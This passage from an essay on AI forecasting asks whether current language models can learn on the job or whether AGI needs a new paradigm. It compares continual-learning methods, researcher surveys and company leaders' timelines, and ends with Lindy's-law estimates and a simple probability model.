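In the old task, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. With both weights at 1, the network gets this right. In a new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 3. Training on the new task raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because its input is zero. The network now outputs 4 on the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training on both together would find them.

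Mixing old data with the new therefore prevents much of the forgetting, but someone has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) found, using data from Bosch, that this is often impractical in factories. Bosch introduced 25 product configurations over five years, and its machines produced too much data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary further training. A general assistant has a harder problem, however, because professions probably differ from one another much more than product configurations do.

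### Who thinks the gap blocks AGI, and why

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent more than 100 hours trying to use LLMs for his own production work. Patel (2025) rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, but it bothered him more that they did not improve. When he wrote an essay with a model and rewrote the first few paragraphs, its suggestions became good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

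Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Summaries of past work did not solve the problem for him either. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement he had worked out with it because its summary left out the reason for the change.

In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that developers' spending shows that current models can't learn on the job. Developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which a system that could learn on the job would not need. He describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares slides differently, and nobody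 can afford a training project for each small task like this. He imagines AI agents that learn different jobs and then pool what they have learned in a single model.

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, give a different reason in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data is running out and that a system trained to imitate people cannot go far beyond what people know. As an example of the alternative, they cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning.

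They want agents that live through one long stream of experience, act in the world and plan with a learned world model. Rewards would come from measured results, because a person who judges an action in advance may miss the value of a new idea. For example, a health assistant could help a user get fitter by combining heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward. If the user became unhappy with the results, the system would adjust how it combined the measurements.

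Silver and Sutton think today's technology is a good enough foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms, and they count adapting within a context window as a form of learning. They could therefore accept that current approaches are sufficient with additions. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly about $1 billion, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

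In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of what he calls brain-like AGI, distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. No set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without 20 years of learning, and he thinks notes can't replace learning for a model with fixed weights either.

He also argues that a model cannot acquire the ability to learn by imitating a learner. If a transformer watched another program learn the video game Breakout over a million steps, it could learn to play as well as that program. But the program improved by changing its own weights, and a transformer with fixed weights would have to simulate all those changes in its temporary activity. Byrnes therefore doubts that the transformer would keep improving as the program would.

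He thinks real continual learning needs an algorithm with explicit rules for choosing actions and for permanently updating the weights, as in the game-playing system AlphaZero and, he believes, the human brain. He expects someone to invent one eventually, and hopes people will know how to make it safe before then.

### Learning a subject from a textbook in the context window

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment that could test his claim. Developers train an LLM on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

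He reasons that the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take in sequence, then starts again at the first layer for the next token. By then a human student would have changed a little, but the model's weights stay the same.

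One reader objected that a reasoning model can write down what it has worked out, which carries the result from its last layers back to its first, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations suited to itself. Byrnes replied that such an explanation is only another page of the textbook, which the model still has to make sense of in a single pass.

This reply seems too strong. Writing out steps lets models do things they cannot do in one pass. GPT-5, for example, has correctly added lists of more than 2,000 numbers this way. But addition requires no new concepts, so the example does not refute his prediction about linear algebra.

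In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment resembling a small version of the test. They asked models for very simple programs in two obscure languages. One has only eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells. In the other, Befunge, the program runs along paths on a grid. The prompt included each language's complete rules and some explained examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the printing tasks, the prompt contained ten examples.

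| Model | Eight-command: print two letters | Sort five items | Copy five characters | Befunge: print two letters | Fibonacci numbers | Factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 65 | 1 | 95 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

All these tasks are easy in Python, so Han and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is tied to the languages they learned it in. They attribute this to pre-training, where a model can often predict the next token from superficial patterns, and they suspect that later reinforcement learning cannot fully undo its reliance on those patterns. They draw a comparison with Go, in which AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started by imitating people. In their own experiment on a small Go board, starting from the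 games of top human players restricted what reinforcement learning could discover later.

Han and colleagues would therefore use reinforcement learning from the start. This is hopeless with ordinary language, because a model that knows nothing would have to find a good answer by chance, and a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10^92 different 20-token answers. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, gradually making them harder, and introducing language later. The model would reason over a short context and learn to read from and write to a large external memory. It would thus store new knowledge outside the reasoning network, which is nearly the opposite of what Byrnes wants.

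The o1 results weaken the claim that pre-training traps a model. If o1 and GPT-4o share a base model, as SemiAnalysis reports, later training raised the score for copying from 0% to 95%, so pre-training had not trapped the model as firmly as claimed. People also find it difficult to sort in a programming language with eight commands.

Newer models have done much better at a related task. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, although those games involve far fewer layers of concepts than linear algebra. Byrnes also cited mathematicians' view that LLMs had not produced useful new concepts, but that was before an AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a completely new construction.

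Some developers are using reinforcement learning earlier in training, but still with text. In *RLP*, a method from 2026, the model writes a short chain of thought before it predicts the next part of a text, and earns a reward if the thought improves the prediction. This happens in the last phase of pre-training, so it only partly does what Han and colleagues propose.

### Methods that learn during use

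Test-time training changes a model's weights while it processes text. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a version called TTT-E2E, developed by Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues at Nvidia, Stanford and other institutions. In an ordinary transformer, attention covers all earlier tokens, so each new token takes more computation than the last. In TTT-E2E, attention covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, for example 8,000.

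The model retains some of the earlier text by training on it as it reads, adjusting its weights by next-token prediction as in pre-training. In experiments, accuracy remained stable as the context grew, and the time per token stayed constant.

At the lamp company, January's correction would leave the window within hours, but its effect on the weights could remain. Compressing text this way may lose exact details, such as which shops the contract covers. The method is also meant to handle one long input, so using it for months of work would require keeping the changed weights and making sure the changes did not slowly erase older skills.

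Nested Learning, by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, addresses this second problem with several memories that change at different speeds. The researchers point out that a transformer has only two speeds. Attention adapts to every token but keeps nothing after the session, while the layers that store knowledge never change after training. Nested Learning replaces those layers with a series of blocks that update at different intervals.

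Suppose the first block updates every 1,000 tokens, the second every 100,000 and the third every 5 million. At 50,000 tokens a day, the first would update 50 times a day, the second every two days and the third every 100 days. The first block would learn the owner's correction within minutes but might soon lose it as other emails came in. The slower blocks keep what they learn for longer, and the design lets the system recover some of what a faster block has forgotten.

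Behrouz and colleagues' model, Hope, combines these blocks with a part that learns its own rule for updating itself. They tested it on learning new languages, recognising categories introduced one group at a time, and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. They report promising results and call their designs proofs of concept. Showing that such a memory stays reliable through months of work would require a much longer test.

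A third approach tries to limit forgetting by putting as much as possible into the context. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), the text in the context acts as "fast weights", which the system improves in response to written feedback, while reinforcement learning slowly changes the model's real weights. The lamp company's rule about shops would go into the context, and the weights might learn a more general habit, such as checking what kind of customer is writing.

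On reasoning tasks, this method learned from up to three times fewer samples than reinforcement learning alone, and its final performance was higher. The trained models also stayed closer to the original, with up to 70% less KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here q_i is the probability that the original model gives to option i, and p_i is the probability after training. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two answers and training changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If the divergence were 70% lower, at 0.11, the probabilities would change only to 73% and 27%. The models also forgot less, which divergence does not measure directly, and were better at learning a second task afterwards.

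### How much notes and retraining can replace

In a reply to Patel, the newsletter Interconnects calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, models already adapt well to what is in their context, and developers need better ways to choose what goes into it. It predicted that by 2027 these improvements would feel like rapid adaptation.

The heads of AI companies disagree too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026.

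Evidence from 2026 shows that better use of context can help a great deal. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning and summarising its history greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found that improvements to the harness helped more on very large software projects than the author had expected.

Neither result covers months of work in one job, where thousands of small lessons build up. METR's time horizons don't measure this either, because they compare AI with people who are new to a project.

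Models might also get better at keeping notes if developers trained them to do it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests rewarding a model when its notes help it with later tasks. Some of those tasks should be unrelated to the notes, so that the model also learns when to ignore them. Long notes should reduce the reward. The author had not tried this.

Another answer is frequent retraining, which does change the weights. One writer of the forecast *AI 2027* replied to Patel that developers could train models on recent work every week and later every day. A company could also train a model on the combined experience of many copies. If an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, 10,000 copies gathering that experience could still let it learn the skill ten times as fast.

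This works for skills that many customers need, such as doing a tax return. It helps much less with one podcaster's taste or one laboratory's slides, because there is only one source of experience. For example, 10,000 copies at other firms would learn nothing about the lamp company's contract. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of a job that differ from one employer to the next.

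Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Patel's essay that reinforcement learning on the job could work much as human learning does. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree that were shrinking. He also thought that simple further training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that poor general ability was holding AI back more than a lack of learning on the job.

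Byrnes objects less to retraining than to notes. He thinks continual learning requires changing a model's weights, but that doing so is far from enough. He accepts that a system that repeatedly collects data and trains on it might count as continual learning, but he doubts that a group of LLMs cut off from people could use such a system to build new concepts and add them to their own weights. A reader pointed him to Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 method from Sakana AI in which a second network converts new information into small weight changes almost instantly. He said it did not meet his definition, which requires open-ended learning that keeps building on itself.

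### A test that could separate the two views

Removing everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data would be very hard. Researchers could instead invent a subject in which each concept depends on earlier ones, and give a model with fixed weights a textbook on it. If the model could extend the subject as well as a person who had studied it for weeks, Byrnes's main prediction would be wrong. Researchers could also vary the number of layers of concepts to test whether the model fails beyond a certain depth, as his argument implies.

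Patel proposes testing whether, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn as well as a human in any office job by 2032. But an AI editor with excellent notes could pass, so the test cannot show whether lasting changes to the model's weights are necessary.

A better comparison would give two copies of the same model the same job for six months, with equal computing budgets. Both would have notes, retrieval and long contexts, but only one would update its weights. Every month, researchers would test both copies on old tasks, to measure forgetting, and on new cases that depend on several earlier lessons.

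If Byrnes is right about fixed weights, the copy that relies on notes should stop improving as the lessons come to depend on one another, while the copy whose weights are updated should keep improving, given a good enough learning algorithm. If Interconnects is right, the two should perform about equally well. Both might also stop improving well before they match a human employee. The problem would then probably be that current models learn too little from each experience, which storing the lessons in the weights would not fix.

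## If a new paradigm is needed, how long it might take

If a model with fixed weights cannot build new knowledge, as Byrnes argues, AGI will require someone to find a method that can and turn it into a working system. Someone could find that method next year, so AGI isn't necessarily decades away, though people who think current approaches are insufficient often conclude that it must be. The evidence on how long it might take is thin and consists mostly of expert opinion and a short history of earlier paradigms.

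### What researchers thought in early 2025

The most quoted survey is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which received responses from 475 people for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students. The report found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Respondents could skip topics, and only slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

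The survey's phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than language models, though press coverage often narrowed it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, for example, reported the result as a judgment about scaling up LLMs. Because the question was about "scaling up", someone who expected AGI from today's models plus a better memory could have answered "unlikely", and so could someone who expected a new paradigm within two years. The survey is therefore evidence that scaling is not enough for AGI, but it provides very little evidence about timing.

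Many respondents also favoured methods outside deep learning. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that a symbolic component could check whether a language model's answer makes logical sense. The later ARC-AGI-3 results weaken the case for building such a component separately.

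AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* quotes Stuart Russell, a panel member, as saying that "the benefits of scaling in the conventional sense had plateaued". Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which fits his remark, but the respondents had seen very little of it. The panel's list of weaknesses is less out of date. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that it included long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events, and the last two are still open problems.

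In 2023, before reasoning models existed, the research group AI Impacts asked nearly 3,000 machine learning researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives their answers as a 25% chance by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. Researchers as a group therefore already gave early AGI a substantial chance.

### What the heads of AI companies expect

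Company leaders give much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years and that compute was the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). His estimate was three to five years in June and two to three in October, which moved the middle of his range from mid-2030 to spring 2029.

Hassabis illustrates his high standard for AGI with an "Einstein test". In *It's Soon*, Kanchwala describes a version in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to derive general relativity by itself. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 程 (2026) describes a version in which the cut-off is 1901 and the AI has to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Both require the kind of jump that Zahavy thinks LLMs cannot make. Hassabis apparently expects AI to make it within three years, although 24matins' *Demis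 Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that his company still has several technical limits to overcome.

Kanchwala reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by early 2028. Hermes (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" on a podcast only days before Greg Brockman declared the AGI era. LeCun is far more cautious. According to 程, the most he hopes for within five years is proof that researchers are on the right path.

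These people see unreleased models, but most also run companies that raise money on the expectation of rapid progress. They mostly give dates without saying how many breakthroughs they are assuming. One exception is a 2025 forecast, which ITU takes from TIME magazine, that AGI could be five to ten years away with "a few big breakthroughs" beyond the language models of the time.

### Lindy's law and the wait for a successor

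Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, tries to estimate from history how long a new paradigm might take. Alexander lists the main advances behind today's models as neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and test-time compute (2024). He then asks at which of these stages critics think AI went wrong. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects LLMs, so he needs an advance about as big as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, so he may need one as big as deep learning.

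To turn this into a date, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted t years can expect to last about t more. *Lindy’s Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces the law to commentary on television by the journalist Albert Goldman, some 60 years ago, and makes a first attempt to test it on scientific theories. It has a simple mathematical form. If a paradigm has gone t years without a successor, the chance of waiting more than another s years is

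$$P(\text{wait} > s) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between one paradigm and the next. If the whole gap lasts T years, then t/T, the fraction of the gap that has passed, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than s if T is more than t + s, or equivalently if t/T is less than t/(t + s). The chance of that is t/(t + s).

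| Last advance of this size | Years since | 25% chance by | 50% by | 75% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 | 2107 |
| Deep learning | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 | 2170 |

Alexander stresses the first of these chances, arguing that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years, about when believers in LLMs expect AGI. He is right that "LLMs can't do it" is a poor reason to ignore the next decade. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years, so it supports long forecasts as well as short ones.

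### What counts as a paradigm

The estimate depends heavily on which landmark the wait is measured from. If test-time compute counts as a paradigm, the median wait for another is two years. If AGI needs a break with neural networks, the starting point is about 70 years ago, and the chance of a break reaches 25% only after about 23 more years. Alexander dismisses the second case because the human brain is a neural network. This is a good argument for neural networks in a broad sense, but it does not show that AGI requires training them as deep learning does, and he concedes that the brain may learn differently.

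The start of a paradigm is also hard to date. The multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning are both neural networks with several layers, but they are 43 years apart on Alexander's list because the later date marks when the idea began to work well. The transformer's successor may likewise exist already, and candidates include JEPAs, NCAs and networks that keep updating their weights. If one of them is the answer, someone still has to make it work at scale, and the number of years since 2017 is a poor guide to how long that will take.

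The gaps between the landmarks after 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, and four gaps are far too few to show that they follow Lindy's law or any other. The law can also be badly wrong at a particular moment. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given deep learning about a 2% chance of arriving within a year and a median date of 2051. This does not refute the law, because its forecasts are always longest just before a gap ends. But it can only be right on average over many moments, so a single forecast made today could still be far off.

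### Whether the next idea is harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the next paradigm might take longer to find than the last. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers as they mature, and that the two effects usually roughly cancel. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems are beginning to help, he expects faster progress than Lindy's law predicts.

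This argument mainly affects the chance of a long wait. For the transformer, the law gives a 10% chance of a successor in the coming year. If none has appeared by 2035, the chance for the following year falls to about 5%, because a long wait is evidence that the gap is long. If growing research effort instead kept the chance at 10% every year, the chance of a successor within three years would rise only from 25% to 27%, but the chance of waiting more than 27 years would fall from 25% to 6%.

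However, more researchers help only if they look for something new. Alexander also writes that the leading laboratories won't risk new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If so, most of the added researchers are refining the existing paradigm. But investors have put about a billion dollars each into LeCun's company and David Silver's, so the search does not depend entirely on the laboratories that build LLMs.

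A more serious problem is that AGI may need several breakthroughs. The table below assumes that researchers have a steady 10% chance per year of making each one.

| Breakthroughs needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.7 years | 6.6 years |
| Two, with both searches starting now | 6.6 years | 11.7 years |
| Two, the second search starting after the first succeeds | 9.1 years | 15.9 years |

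Needing a second breakthrough more than doubles the time to a 25% chance, the figure Alexander's argument relies on. But one idea might fix several of the weaknesses AAAI's panel listed. A good method for continual learning, for instance, could also provide the missing memory of past events.

### From a new idea to a finished system

A new method also has to grow from a small demonstration into a leading model. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes the New York Times as writing in 2025 that the necessary idea could arrive tomorrow, but the industry would still need years to develop it. Alexander expects this stage to be short. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. A laboratory that believed in a new method in 2030 could quickly train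 it at the scale of a human brain.

Scaling seems to have been only part of the delay, since his own list includes training on human feedback and test-time compute as separate landmarks. Researchers therefore took seven years to discover how to get a transformer to reason. A successor could reuse some of those discoveries, as RoboJEPA reused the transformer itself, but how much it could reuse depends on how different it is.

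Existing hardware would also suit some candidates better than others. An NCA has to run many small steps one after another, which wastes much of the power of chips built for large parallel calculations. A robot that learns from physical experience would probably be limited by data, since it has to practise in real time. Alexander's argument works best for a method that, like the transformer, improves mainly with more computation on data that companies already have.

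He also claims that if LLMs stop improving, laboratories will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then resume at the old pace. He therefore recommends extrapolating from LLMs whether or not they can reach AGI. This is possible, but it assumes that a good proposal will already exist when the old method fails, and that small tests will show that it works. When the multi-layer perceptron stalled, no such proposal revived progress for four decades.

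### Why the effects may come later than AGI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus more on what happens after AGI arrives than on when it arrives. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet.

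Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Suppose discovery takes three years and trials take seven. An AI that found the drug instantly would shorten the process from ten years to seven, and a much better AI would not shorten it further. They want researchers to ask whether simulated testing and reformed regulation could make the trials faster too.

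They contrast their position with "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. Neither side can test this yet. The obstacles seem strongest where biology or law limits the pace, and weakest inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. Even there, Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If this gap persists, automated research will help less in finding a new paradigm.

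Forecasts therefore need to separate the date of AGI from the date of its effects. If hospitals and courts take 15 years to reorganise around AI, a three-year wait for a new paradigm makes little difference to them. It matters much more to people preparing for dangers that don't depend on such reorganisation, such as a powerful system escaping its developers' control.

### Combining the two possibilities

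A forecaster who is unsure whether current methods suffice does not have to pick a side. If p is the probability that they do, F(s) the chance of AGI within s years if they do, and G(s) the chance if they don't, then

$$P(\text{AGI within } s \text{ years}) = p\,F(s) + (1-p)\,G(s)$$

All the inputs in the next table are illustrative. The values of F are assumed. The values of G come from Lindy's law with t = 9, assuming that only one breakthrough is needed and that developing it takes two years. A five-year forecast therefore leaves three years to find the new method, and the chance of finding it in that time is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%.

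| Years from now | F: current methods suffice | G: new paradigm needed | Combined, p = 80% | Combined, p = 50% | Combined, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 25% | 53% | 43% | 32% |
| 10 | 85% | 47% | 77% | 66% | 55% |
| 20 | 95% | 67% | 89% | 81% | 72% |

Someone who gives current methods only a 20% chance of being sufficient would still estimate a 32% chance of AGI within five years. Much of this comes from the optimistic assumptions behind G. If the new paradigm requires an advance as big as deep learning (t = 16) and five years of development, G is zero at five years, and the combined chance falls to 12%. Two people who agree that LLMs are probably insufficient can therefore give five-year estimates that differ by a factor of almost three because they expect different things of the successor.

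The three meanings of "sufficient" affect different parts of the formula. Sufficiency with additions belongs in p, as long as the forecaster decides beforehand what counts as an addition, while sufficiency for research raises G. If automated research doubled the pace of the search, three years of searching would achieve what would otherwise take six, and G at five years would rise from 25% to 40%.

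AAAI's 76% is the share of people who held a particular view about scaling alone, so it would be a mistake to use it as the value of 1 − p. Even if 1 − p were 76%, the table's other inputs would give a 33% chance of AGI within five years.

p should also change as time passes. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and five years go by without AGI. In the table, that outcome has a 40% chance if current methods suffice and a 75% chance if they don't, so p should fall to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.375), or about 35%.
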